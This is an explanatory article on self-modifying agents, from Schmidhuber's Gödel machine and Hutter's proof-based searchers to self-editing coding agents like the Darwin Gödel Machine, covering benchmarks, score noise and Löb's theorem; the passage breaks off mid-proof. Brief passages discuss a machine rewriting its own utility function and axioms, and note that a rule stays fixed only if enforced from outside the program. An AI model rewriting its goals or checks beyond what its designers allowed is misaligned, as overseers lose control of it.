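# Self-modifying agents, from the Gödel machine to self-improving coding agents

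## What a self-modifying agent is and how its gains are measured

A self-modifying agent is a program that rewrites its own code to perform better. In more ambitious designs, it can also rewrite the code that does the rewriting. The idea is decades older than today's AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed its best-known theoretical form, the Gödel machine, in 2003. A Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Most recent working examples are programs built around a language model. They edit the software surrounding the model, run a set of test tasks, and keep versions that do well.

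Earlier self-modifying systems had to search through assembly-like code or raw network weights, a huge space in which useful changes are rare, as Ren, Chen and colleagues recount in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Language models made self-modification practical because they can already write plausible code, so many more of their proposed changes are worth testing.

### Model, scaffold and improver

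A present-day agent has two parts. One is the language model, a neural network whose numerical weights hold what it learned in training. The other is the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model: its prompts, its memory, the tools it can call, and the control logic that decides what happens when. (Some researchers say "harness" instead.) Ren and colleagues write the agent at time $t$ as a pair,

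$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma_t$ for the scaffold. An agent can therefore improve in two places. Changing the weights is slow and costly, and it affects the model's behaviour everywhere. Changing the scaffold is faster and easier to undo. When the scaffold changes and the weights do not, the model is "frozen".

Editing only the scaffold can greatly change what a given model can do. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites scores for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug-fixing tasks. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold built on document retrieval and 28.3% with a later scaffold called CodeR. People wrote both scaffolds, whereas a self-modifying agent tries to find such gains by itself.

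Ren and colleagues count a change as self-modification only if it alters the agent's weights or scaffold and is still in place when the next task starts. By this definition, most of what changes while an agent runs is not self-modification. For example, an agent fixing a bug builds up a conversation history and a plan, but discards both when the task ends.

The improver is whatever proposes and writes those durable changes. It can be a separate program or the agent itself. A coding agent is a language model whose scaffold lets it read, write and run code to complete programming tasks. It is well suited to being its own improver because its scaffold is also code, so editing the scaffold is another programming task.

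*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-modifying coding agent built around a frozen model. The starting agent had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The file tool could only show or replace a whole file. To fix a bug on line 1,412 of a 3,000-line file, the agent would have to read all 3,000 lines and write them all out again, and it could damage something along the way. During the experiment, the agent edited its file tool so that it could view a chosen range of lines and replace a particular string. This made every later task that involved a long file easier, without changing the model's weights.

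### The loop

Nearly all of these systems repeat the same cycle. The system chooses an existing version of the agent. The improver proposes a change, such as letting the file viewer accept a first and last line, and writes it into a copy of the code. The system then runs the new version on test tasks and keeps or discards it depending on the results.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, compress the cycle into three functions. $P$ produces a candidate from the current system, $F$ attaches feedback such as a test score, and $R$ decides what to retain:

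$$A_{t+1} = R\big(A_t,\ (F \circ P)(A_t)\big).$$

The formula helps in comparing designs because two systems that look alike can differ in any of the three functions. For example, they can differ in how they choose a starting point. Some systems always modify the latest version, which gives a single chain, while others store old versions in an archive and can branch from any of them, which gives a tree. Zhou and colleagues also describe systems in which a new version draws on several lineages.

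The rule for keeping a change varies just as much. A greedy system keeps a new version only if it beats the old one. The Darwin Gödel Machine archives every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one.

### Three kinds of self-improvement

The phrase "self-improving" covers arrangements that work quite differently, and the difference lies in what happens to the improver.

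In the simplest arrangement, a fixed program improves another program. Zhang and colleagues give the example of ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), in which a "meta-agent" writes new agents, tests them, and uses the results to write the next batch. The agents improve while the meta-agent stays the same. If the meta-agent gave one of its agents a line-range option, that agent would fix bugs more easily, but the meta-agent would still write the next batch with its original tools.

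A program can also improve itself with a fixed improver. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 is an early example. The results of play changed how the program played later, but the learning procedure stayed the same. Some language-model agents with long-term memory also work this way. A-MEM, one of the systems that Zhou and colleagues survey, uses a fixed procedure to turn its interaction records into notes and keep revising the links between them.

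Finally, some programs can also change their improver. Researchers call these self-referential. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that solves programming tasks also edits the scaffold, so it can use the improved file tool in its next self-edit. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes such systems by whether a retained change alters how the next improvement is made. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) likewise reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that revise their improver.

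In practice the line is blurry, because a system may be able to change only some parts of its improver. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its tools and workflow, but Zhang and colleagues fixed the rules for selecting which archived agent to modify and for maintaining the archive. Zhou and colleagues therefore classify it as a "joint" design, part self-update and part outside control. Hyperagents, a later system, can also edit the agent that proposes improvements. The Gödel machine is the limiting case, at least in theory, because it can change even its proof searcher.

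The distinction matters because of an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". An explosion requires an improver that itself gets better. If the improver is fixed, there is no particular reason to expect the tenth round to go better than the first, and some reason to expect it to go worse, since the easy changes go first. But a changing improver is not enough. Suppose the first round of self-editing adds 10 points (percentage points of tasks solved) and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The agent would improve forever,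 but its total gain would never exceed 20 points. An explosion also requires gains that compound, so that each improvement makes later ones larger, faster or cheaper. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that some systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce later updates, but that nobody has yet shown reliable acceleration.

### What the benchmarks test

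A clean way to compare two improvers is to give them the same starting agent and see which one improves it more. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* sets out such a comparison for robots, in which the learner starts with the same memory and behaviour each time and only the improver's code and memory differ. This is awkward because the whole improvement process has to run at least twice. Most experiments with coding agents instead score the agent on ordinary programming tasks. This relies on the assumption, which Zhang and colleagues state openly, that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks is also better at modifying itself. The assumption is plausible because self-modification is a programming task, but it may not hold, because deciding what is worth changing in a coding agent is harder than fixing a bug that someone has already described.

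Two benchmarks recur in this work, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as a problem report (an "issue") on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a developer later fixed the problem. The agent receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and must edit the code to solve the problem. In one task that OpenAI quotes, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it uses a variable before giving it a value.

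Scoring is automatic and uses two groups of tests that the agent never sees. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, so they check whether the agent's edit works. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the original developer's fix, so they check whether the edit has broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and the agent's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

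"Verified" refers to a round of human checking. The original SWE-bench held many tasks that a competent programmer could unfairly fail. In one, the report said that a function ignored its `copy` setting, but the hidden test required a deprecation warning with exact wording that the report never mentioned. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 tasks, with three people labelling each one, and removed the 68.3% in which any of the three found a serious fault. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified tend to be short. The developers judged that 196 would take under 15 minutes to fix and only 45 would take more than an hour. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that this is because scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training.

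Published scores do not always cover the full 500 tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the 484 that work on its own machines, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Experiments on self-modifying agents often use far fewer, because researchers have to test dozens of versions of each agent.

Polyglot is a benchmark from the makers of Aider, an open-source programming assistant. It has 225 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, taken from the teaching site Exercism. Aider (2024) chose them by how hard they were for seven language models of the time, which attempted all 697 Exercism exercises in those languages. All seven models solved 258 of the exercises, and none solved 66. Aider kept the exercises that three models or fewer had solved, aiming to spread the scores of the leading models of late 2024 between about 5% and 50%.

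A Polyglot task mostly asks for a solution from scratch in a single file, whereas a SWE-bench task may need edits to several files in a large project. Polyglot is also scored with tests. On the public leaderboard, a model that fails gets the test results and a second attempt, and the main score counts tasks solved within two attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt, without access to the test results, so their Polyglot scores are lower than they would be under leaderboard rules and aren't comparable with leaderboard entries.

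### How noisy a score is

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks, and the same model can succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next. If an agent's true success rate is $p$ and it attempts $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score, which is the typical distance between the score and the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If an agent solves half its tasks, the standard error of its measured success rate is $\sqrt{0.25/60} \approx 0.065$, or about 6.5 percentage points, with 60 tasks and about 3.5 points with 200. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

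| Tasks | Standard error at 50% | Range that holds about 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 19% to 81% |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 37% to 63% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 43% to 57% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 46% to 54% |

These sizes match real experiments. To save money, Zhang and colleagues tested each new agent on 10 SWE-bench tasks, mainly to check that it could still edit code, and then tested those that passed on 60. They tested an agent on 200 tasks only if it scored above 40% and ranked among the top two in the archive.

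Comparing two versions is harder than scoring one, because both scores are noisy. If two agents with success rates near 50% each attempt a separate set of 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points. If the line-range option raises the true success rate by 3 points, a respectable gain for one small edit, the agent would solve fewer than two extra tasks out of 60 on average. For a 3-point difference to equal two standard errors, each agent would need a separate set of roughly 2,200 tasks, more than four times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

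Running both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison much more precise, because tasks that both solve or both fail drop out. Suppose that, out of 200 tasks, the edited agent solves 16 that its parent failed and fails 10 that its parent solved. The gain is still 3 points, but its standard error falls from 5 points to about 2.5, which is still too large to tell a useful edit from a lucky run.

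The formula also assumes that tasks are drawn independently from a larger pool, but SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects. An agent that cannot handle one project's test setup may fail many of that project's tasks, so the uncertainty about how it would do on other projects is probably larger than the formula implies. But if the same agent is rerun on the same tasks, its scores vary less than the formula implies, because some tasks are so easy or so hard that the result hardly ever changes.

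A self-modifying system makes comparisons like these repeatedly. With 60 tasks per version, it will keep some edits that do nothing and drop some that help. If it then reports the highest score among dozens of versions, that score will probably be too high, an error known as best-of-many bias. Testing the winning agent on held-out tasks that were not used to choose it removes this bias, though the new score still has a standard error.

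## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will bring more reward than carrying on unchanged. It relies on this proof instead of noisy test scores. The proof starts from axioms that describe the program, its hardware and its surroundings. The paper consists of definitions and theorems, with no experiments.

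The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel. In 1931 he showed how a formula of arithmetic can refer to itself, and used such a formula to prove that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Self-reference lets the machine prove statements about its own code, but because some true statements are unprovable, it may miss rewrites that would help.

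Schmidhuber had another reason for preferring proof, unrelated to noisy scores. His machine has a single lifetime in which to collect as much reward as it can. Testing how much a way of behaving earns over a lifetime would take the whole lifetime, so the machine could test only one. With a proof, the machine can predict the result of a test it has no time to run.

### One program with two jobs

The hardware works in discrete steps, or cycles, numbered from 1 up to the end of the machine's life at $T$, which the machine may or may not know. A string of bits called the state, $s$, holds everything in memory. In each cycle a fixed rule $F$ computes the next state from the current state and the state of the environment:

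$$s(t) = F\big(s(t-1),\ Env(t-1)\big).$$

Within $s$, the variable *time* is a clock, $x$ holds inputs from the environment, $y$ holds outputs such as commands to a robot's motors, and $p$ is the software. At the start, $p$ contains a problem solver $e$ and a proof searcher. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm. The proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for useful rewrites of $p$. Both are part of $p$, so a rewrite can change the searcher as well as the solver. Only the clock, the inputs and other parts of $s$ that the hardware controls cannot be rewritten.

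The machine's goal is a utility function. Schmidhuber's standard choice is the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\ \sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau)\ \middle|\ s, Env\ \right].$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward in cycle $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ is an average over the ways the environment might behave. The machine does not need the exact probabilities $\mu$, only a set of possibilities that contains them. Because the sum runs over a limited number of remaining cycles, time spent searching for proofs leaves less time to earn reward. The same formula covers ordinary computing problems. To make the machine look for a short round trip through a network, for example, a designer can set all rewards to zero except one at time $T$, equal to 1 divided by the length of the best route found by then. Designers can also choose a different goal, such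 as making the worst case as good as possible, if they can define it formally.

### What the machine knows about itself

The machine can prove things about its future only if its axioms cover everything that affects that future. Schmidhuber groups them under six headings.

| Axioms | What they cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the state | Unless a jump is due, the instruction pointer goes up by one each cycle |
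| Rewards | What inputs are worth and what computing costs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits read 11 |
| Environment | How inputs may depend on outputs | Inputs follow some computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability theory and operations on bits | The usual laws of expected values |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at the start, including $p$ | Bits 7 to 9 begin as 010 |
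| Utility | The goal | The formula for $u$ above |

The axioms about the initial state describe $p$ and are stored inside $p$, so $p$ must contain a description of itself. This can't be a complete literal copy, because $p$ would then have to be longer than itself. Instead, $p$ can use a familiar technique and contain instructions for printing its own text. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that such a program stores a compact description of its own body, along with code that expands the description when needed.

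### How the searcher writes a proof

A proof in this system is a list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule of inference. The searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and each one tries to write such a list. Six instructions do the work:

- *get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof.
- *apply-rule* applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems and adds the result.
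- *delete-theorem* removes a theorem to free memory.
- *state2theorem* turns the present contents of some part of memory into a theorem.
- *set-switchprog* stores a candidate rewrite in a variable called *switchprog*.
- *check()* tests whether the proof has reached its goal and, if it has, starts the rewrite.

No other instruction can touch the proof, so a technique has no way to insert an invalid step.

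Unlike the other instructions, *state2theorem* brings observation into a formal proof. Suppose a proof technique calls it on bits 6 to 9 at cycle 7,770,000. After 5,555 cycles of checking and reading, it might add the theorem that those bits were 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. The machine can then reason from inputs it has received. It can also run a program and use the output as a theorem, which is sometimes quicker than deducing the output. The instruction does nothing if reading the bits might change them.

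The candidate rewrite, *switchprog*, is itself a program. When it runs, it might alter one line of $p$ or replace all of it.

### The target theorem

The searcher is looking for one particular kind of formula, the target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\ Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\ Env(t_1)\big].$$

*Switchbit* is a bit of the state that starts at 0, and $t_1$ is a cycle in the near future. The symbol $\oplus$ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". The left side is the utility of setting *switchbit* to 1, which makes *switchprog* run. The right side is the utility of leaving it at 0, so that $p$ keeps looking for other rewrites. *Switchprog* does not appear by name because it is already stored in $s(t_1)$.

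When a technique calls *check()*, the instruction tests whether the last formula in the proof is a target theorem. If it is, *check()* determines whether there is still time to act before $t_1$. If there is, it sets *switchbit* to 1, waits for the clock to pass $t_1$, and hands control to *switchprog*. Otherwise, it exits and the search continues. The deadline matters because checking takes time, and a rewrite worth making at one moment may not be worth making later. Only *check()* can set *switchbit* or start *switchprog*.

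To prove the inequality, the machine only has to show which side is larger. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. He suggests that the rewrite's value may be easy to prove when the machine has a long life ahead, because installing it takes negligible time.

Some invented numbers show what such a proof involves. Suppose the machine knows that it has a trillion ($10^{12}$) cycles left. In every 100 cycles the problem solver uses 50 and the proof searcher 50, and 20 of the searcher's cycles go to a subroutine that compares formulas. The solver earns 1 unit of reward per 1,000 cycles of its own work, so the unchanged program would earn 500 million units. A candidate *switchprog* installs a comparison subroutine that gives the same answers in half the time, and passes the 10 saved cycles to the solver. Installation takes a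 million cycles, during which the machine earns nothing. After that the solver works for 60 cycles in every 100, and the total is

$$(10^{12} - 10^6) \times \frac{0.6}{1000} = 599{,}999{,}400 \text{ units},$$

or almost 100 million more.

That is not yet a proof of the target theorem, because the unchanged program could also rewrite itself later. If it would only find the same speed-up again, switching now is still better because the higher rate starts sooner. But it might find a different, better rewrite. The searcher works at the same pace after the speed-up, so it would find the better rewrite either way, but installing the speed-up first would delay it by a million cycles. Suppose the axioms cap reward at 1 unit per 1,000 cycles, and the better rewrite works equally well on the altered program. The delay then loses at most 1,000 units. The speed-up brings in one extra unit every 10,000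 cycles, so it makes up that loss in 10 million cycles. To finish the proof this way, the machine has to show that its present searcher will find nothing better during those 10 million cycles, which are 0.001% of its remaining life. Proving this about its own search could be much harder than doing the arithmetic.

### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's central result, Theorem 4.1, is that whenever the machine runs a *switchprog* after proving a target theorem, running it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This holds for any formally defined utility function, assuming that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict each other. In this sense, the machine doesn't settle for a small gain and miss a large one, even though it makes the first rewrite it can justify.

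The proof is short. At $t_1$ the machine either switches or keeps searching. The utility of continuing to search already includes the value of any other rewrites the machine might find. If an excellent rewrite were about to turn up, searching would be worth more than switching, so the target theorem would be false and the machine could not have proved it.

The last step holds only if the axioms are true as well as consistent. Consistent axioms can still misdescribe the environment, and the machine can then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

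Even with true axioms, a rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to the machine's current proof searcher. Suppose two machines have the same axioms and the same goal, and each can switch to the speed-up from the example. The first machine's searcher would find a rewrite worth 900 million units within a thousand cycles, so the machine cannot prove the target theorem for the speed-up, because waiting is better. The second machine's searcher would not find that rewrite before the end of the machine's life, so the machine may well accept the speed-up. By Theorem 4.1 this choice is globally optimal, although a far better program exists. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the chosen rewrite is best "relative to the given resource limitations and initial proof search strategy".

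The result also guarantees optimality only with respect to the utility function $u$. If the designer left something important out of the rewards, a rewrite can be optimal under $u$ and still be bad for the designer. Because $u$ is an expected value, a rewrite can also turn out badly even if it was optimal when the machine made it. The theorem applies only to rewrites that the machine proves useful, and it doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any.

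Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version of the target theorem, which replaces "higher" with "at least as high". In his example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8.00 pm, and the shop closes at 8.30. The agent has no time to plan the best route, but it may be able to prove quickly that it should change its plans for the evening and set off. It can work out the details of the route, and tomorrow's plans, later. Small changes like this are often easier to justify than a complete rewrite.

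### One level instead of many

The first rewrite could delete the proof searcher, which raises the risk that a later change will be disastrous. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, argues that the first proof already accounts for this risk. The left side of the target theorem counts reward up to the end of the machine's life, so it includes the effects of every later self-change that the first one leads to. If the new program were likely to ruin itself, the left side would be low and the proof would fail.

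The same reasoning removes the need for a hierarchy of learning algorithms. In a more conventional design, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour, a second algorithm might tune the first, and a third might tune the second, but the top one always stays fixed. A Gödel machine applies the same test to every change, whether it affects the solver, the searcher or how the searcher will be changed in future. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the "meta-levels" into one.

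The proof guarantees only the expected total reward, so an individual later change can still be a mistake. The new program doesn't have to keep proving things. If the best policy in an environment is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time. If the new program does keep relying on proofs, the old one must reason about whether those proofs are reliable, and Löb's theorem makes this harder than it appears in Schmidhuber's short argument.

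The machine can also rewrite its utility function, but it judges any such change by its present one. Schmidhuber argues that this would normally stop it from adopting a bogus goal that promises enormous rewards for nothing, since pursuing that goal would be worth little under the present function. This protection depends on the proof, which in turn depends on the axioms. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that the text of the axioms is stored in memory the machine can rewrite. They argue that a designer can make a rule truly unchangeable only by enforcing it from outside the program.

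### BIOPS and its hidden constant

Theorem 4.1 holds for any initial proof searcher. The one that Schmidhuber proposes is BIOPS, short for bias-optimal proof search.

BIOPS lists programs that write proofs, because a short program can write a long proof. A simpler searcher that listed all possible proofs in order of length could not reach long ones in practice, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. BIOPS adapts universal search, a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973 for finding a program that solves a given problem.

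BIOPS gives each proof technique $w$ a probability, which decides its share of the computing time. If the programming language has $K$ instructions and $w$ is $l(w)$ instructions long, a natural choice is

$$P(w) = K^{-l(w)},$$

so shorter techniques get more time. The search runs in phases. In phase $i$, BIOPS takes every technique with a probability of at least $2^{-i}$, runs it for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps, and then erases its temporary results. Each new phase doubles the time for the techniques already in play and admits some less probable ones.

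In a language with 16 instructions, a technique five instructions long has probability $16^{-5} = 2^{-20}$, about one in a million. It first runs in phase 20, for a single step, and gets 512 steps in phase 29 and 1,024 in phase 30. If it needs 1,000 steps to prove a target theorem, it succeeds in phase 30. By the end of that phase, BIOPS may have spent about 2.1 billion steps on all techniques together.

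Schmidhuber proves that BIOPS has the best possible order of complexity. If some technique $w$ needs at most $f(k)$ steps for a proof of difficulty $k$, then BIOPS needs at most

$$O\big(f(k)/P(w)\big) = O\big(f(k)\big)$$

steps. The $O()$ notation ignores constant factors, and $1/P(w)$ counts as a constant because it does not depend on $k$. In the 16-instruction language it is about a million for a technique of five instructions and about a trillion for one of ten. At 125 instructions, still a short program by everyday standards, it reaches $2^{500}$. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, remarks that constants beyond $2^{500}$ make no sense in this universe, and quotes Levin: "Only math nerds would consider $2^{500}$ finite."

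In principle, the Gödel machine can address this problem because BIOPS is part of $p$, so the machine can replace it with something faster once it proves that doing so is worthwhile. But the original BIOPS has to find the first such proof at its original speed. Schmidhuber's paper ends with the question of which useful theorems a designer should supply as extra axioms so that the original BIOPS need not derive them.

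If BIOPS survives the first rewrite, it can build on its earlier success. Schmidhuber suggests spending half of each later search on techniques that begin with the one that worked most recently, and the other half on fresh starts. He had already built a program searcher on this principle, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which looks for programs and tests them without proving anything about itself. On an ordinary personal computer, it first learned to generate strings of some number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. Within a few more days, it reused part of that program to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for up to 30 disks. Schmidhuber reports that the reuse made the search about 1,000 times faster. This style of search can therefore find programs on real hardware, given a suitable language and a well-chosen order of tasks, but finding proofs about a whole computer and its future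 rewards is much harder.

### Hutter's fixed proof searchers

Two earlier designs by Marcus Hutter, then a postdoctoral researcher with Schmidhuber, also choose programs by proof, but their proof searchers can never change.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts from a problem for which someone already has a correct but possibly slow algorithm. His method, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, runs three processes side by side. One takes 10% of the time and lists proofs, looking for any that show that a program $p$ gives the same answers as the known algorithm within some time bound $t_p$. Another takes 10% and calculates what these bounds come to for the input at hand. The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest bound so far. For any such $p$, the total time on an input $x$ is at most

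$$5 \cdot t_p(x) + d_p \cdot time_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where $time_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on $x$.

Hutter's example is multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, which takes about $2n^3$ steps by the standard method. Nobody knows whether an algorithm exists that takes only about $n^2 \log n$ steps. If one does, and has an accompanying proof, HSEARCH will come within a factor of five of its speed on large enough matrices. But the constant $c_p$ grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits, so for a 1,000-bit proof it exceeds $10^{300}$ steps.

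Unlike HSEARCH, AIXI(t,l) handles rewards and a changing environment. It is a limited version of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment and needs unlimited computing power. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* describes how the limited version works. Before acting, the agent goes through every bit string of length $l_P$ and picks out the valid proofs that some program never overestimates its own future reward. Of these programs, it keeps those no longer than $l$ and allows each one $t$ steps per cycle. In every cycle it runs them all and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. The setup takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and each cycle takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$.

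Hutter's systems always incur these overheads, whereas a Gödel machine can try to remove them by rewriting itself. Schmidhuber imagines a Gödel machine that starts with AIXI(t,l) as its problem solver, in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the highest reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof might show that the machine should abandon the long setup and start pressing. But the advantage depends on finding such a proof. Until then, a Gödel machine running BIOPS has its own enormous constant, which multiplies the search time, whereas HSEARCH's constant for proof search is only added to it.

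### Improvements it must ignore

Schmidhuber acknowledges two limits in the original paper. Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful from the machine's axioms, so the machine must ignore them even if it has unlimited time and memory. He notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which it could never prove any target theorem. A real machine also has limited resources, so it must ignore any improvement whose proof it cannot find within its available time and memory.

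Schmidhuber plays down the first limit. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs compute, but he objects that it concerns infinite domains, while a machine with a limited life faces a limited number of events. He also argues that if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, humans cannot do much with it either. That seems wrong about engineering, where programmers routinely adopt changes they have tested but never proved useful. Schmidhuber's own earlier success-story algorithm kept changes based on measured reward. A Gödel machine could count test results as evidence, but it would still need to prove that acting on them raises expected utility.

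Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, make the first limit more exact. In their simplest model, a program scores 1 if it halts on a given input with the output 1, and 0 otherwise. To certify that program $q$ improves on program $p$, a proof must establish that $p$ scores 0. That can be hard, because $p$ may run forever, and watching it for any finite time can't confirm this. A computer can list all the improvements provable from a fixed set of axioms by generating every proof, but Moser and colleagues show that no computer can list all the true improvements. The machine must therefore miss infinitely many of them, because if it missed only finitely many, someone could complete the list by adding those by hand.

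Missing infinitely many improvements may not matter much in practice, since the machine may still find plenty of good ones. The limit on time and space is more serious because it applies even to improvements that have a proof.

Testing every candidate with a time limit avoids the problem of programs that run for ever. Moser and colleagues show that a system can then run every candidate on a finite list and correctly identify which ones raise the timed score. But an update can raise the timed score while reducing the number of tasks the program could eventually solve. They construct a series of $k$ updates that all pass the test, raising the number of tasks solved within the limit from 0 to $k$. The number that the program would solve given enough time falls from $2k$ to $k$, because each update gains one fast answer and loses two slow ones.

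## Why no working Gödel machine has replaced human programmers

A Gödel machine that maintained real software would need axioms about its surroundings that nobody knows how to write, and would then have to find very long proofs. Even if someone supplied perfect axioms and unlimited computing time, the machine would still face Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

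### Axioms for a file tool

In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, a coding agent gave its file tool a line-range option. A programmer would accept that edit after a few trials. A Gödel machine would first have to prove that the edit increases its reward over its remaining lifetime. Whether it does depends on how long the files in future tasks will be, how often the agent will need to see whole files, and how the language model will use the new option. The axioms could include the model's weights, but nobody can specify which bug reports people will submit in the future.

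A Gödel machine doesn't need certainty about the future, because Schmidhuber lets its axioms describe a set of possible environments, but someone has to choose that set. A set broad enough to be sure of including the real world also includes worlds where a proposed change does harm. For example, an option to view only part of a file could lead a coding agent to read ten lines and miss the cause of a bug further down. The machine then needs a weight for each world before it can prove anything about the change's average effect. A narrower set makes proofs easier, but if it leaves out the real world, their conclusions may not hold there.

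Real hardware also makes errors, so axioms about what each instruction does are only approximately true. In two paragraphs, Schmidhuber suggests a probabilistic version of the machine, in which every theorem holds only with some probability. He thinks this may be the most realistic approach.

He answers the objection that automated theorem proving is too hard by arguing that computers already help to prove major results, such as the four-colour theorem, and that humans also struggle to find hard proofs. Better theorem provers would shorten the search. But even a perfect prover could not derive a conclusion that the axioms don't support, and the axioms needed for the file tool are missing.

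### What Steunebrink built

Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, tried to build a Gödel machine. The project produced *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, and a second paper in 2012. Steunebrink described its progress in a 2013 interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that was consulting on the project.

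By then Steunebrink had a programming system called Sleight. It translates programs from Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and runs them on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A program running on Sleight can read and change its own source code, its variables and its call stack (the record of function calls that have not yet finished). Sleight can also run several processes at once, which a Gödel machine needs for its problem solver and proof searcher. A process can cripple itself, but Steunebrink said it could not crash the virtual machine.

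Much of the work on Sleight went into timing. A machine that could edit itself only at 2 am each night would have full access to its code but little control over when to change it. Sleight therefore runs in very small blocks and can be interrupted between any two of them, at about 50 million points per second on an ordinary desktop computer. Steunebrink also had to decide what happens when a program inspects its own call stack, since each step of the inspection changes the stack. By default, Sleight pauses the process being inspected.

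Steunebrink believed the problem of how a system could inspect itself at any time was solved. But he was still describing Sleight's rules of operation in a form that programs running on it could reason about. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they usually assume that the data they reason about doesn't change, and here the data would include the running prover itself. The interview includes no example of a rewrite that the system had proved to be useful.

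He wasn't optimistic that anyone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait. He expected that people would have to raise AI systems somewhat like children, with regular tests and corrections, and he was working on a separate project along those lines. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle for the Gödel machine.

### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems, and suppose it is strong enough for arithmetic. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ has a proof of $\varphi$". Anyone who relies on $T$ assumes that $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, or in words, that if $T$ proves a statement then the statement is true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows how little of this $T$ can prove about itself:

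$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If $T$ could prove that any $T$-proof of the conjecture would be correct, the conjecture would already be a theorem of $T$, with no further work on prime numbers. In general, unless $T$ proves a statement, it cannot prove that a $T$-proof of that statement would be correct.

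The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to its own provability, much as Gödel's sentence does. $L$ is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$".

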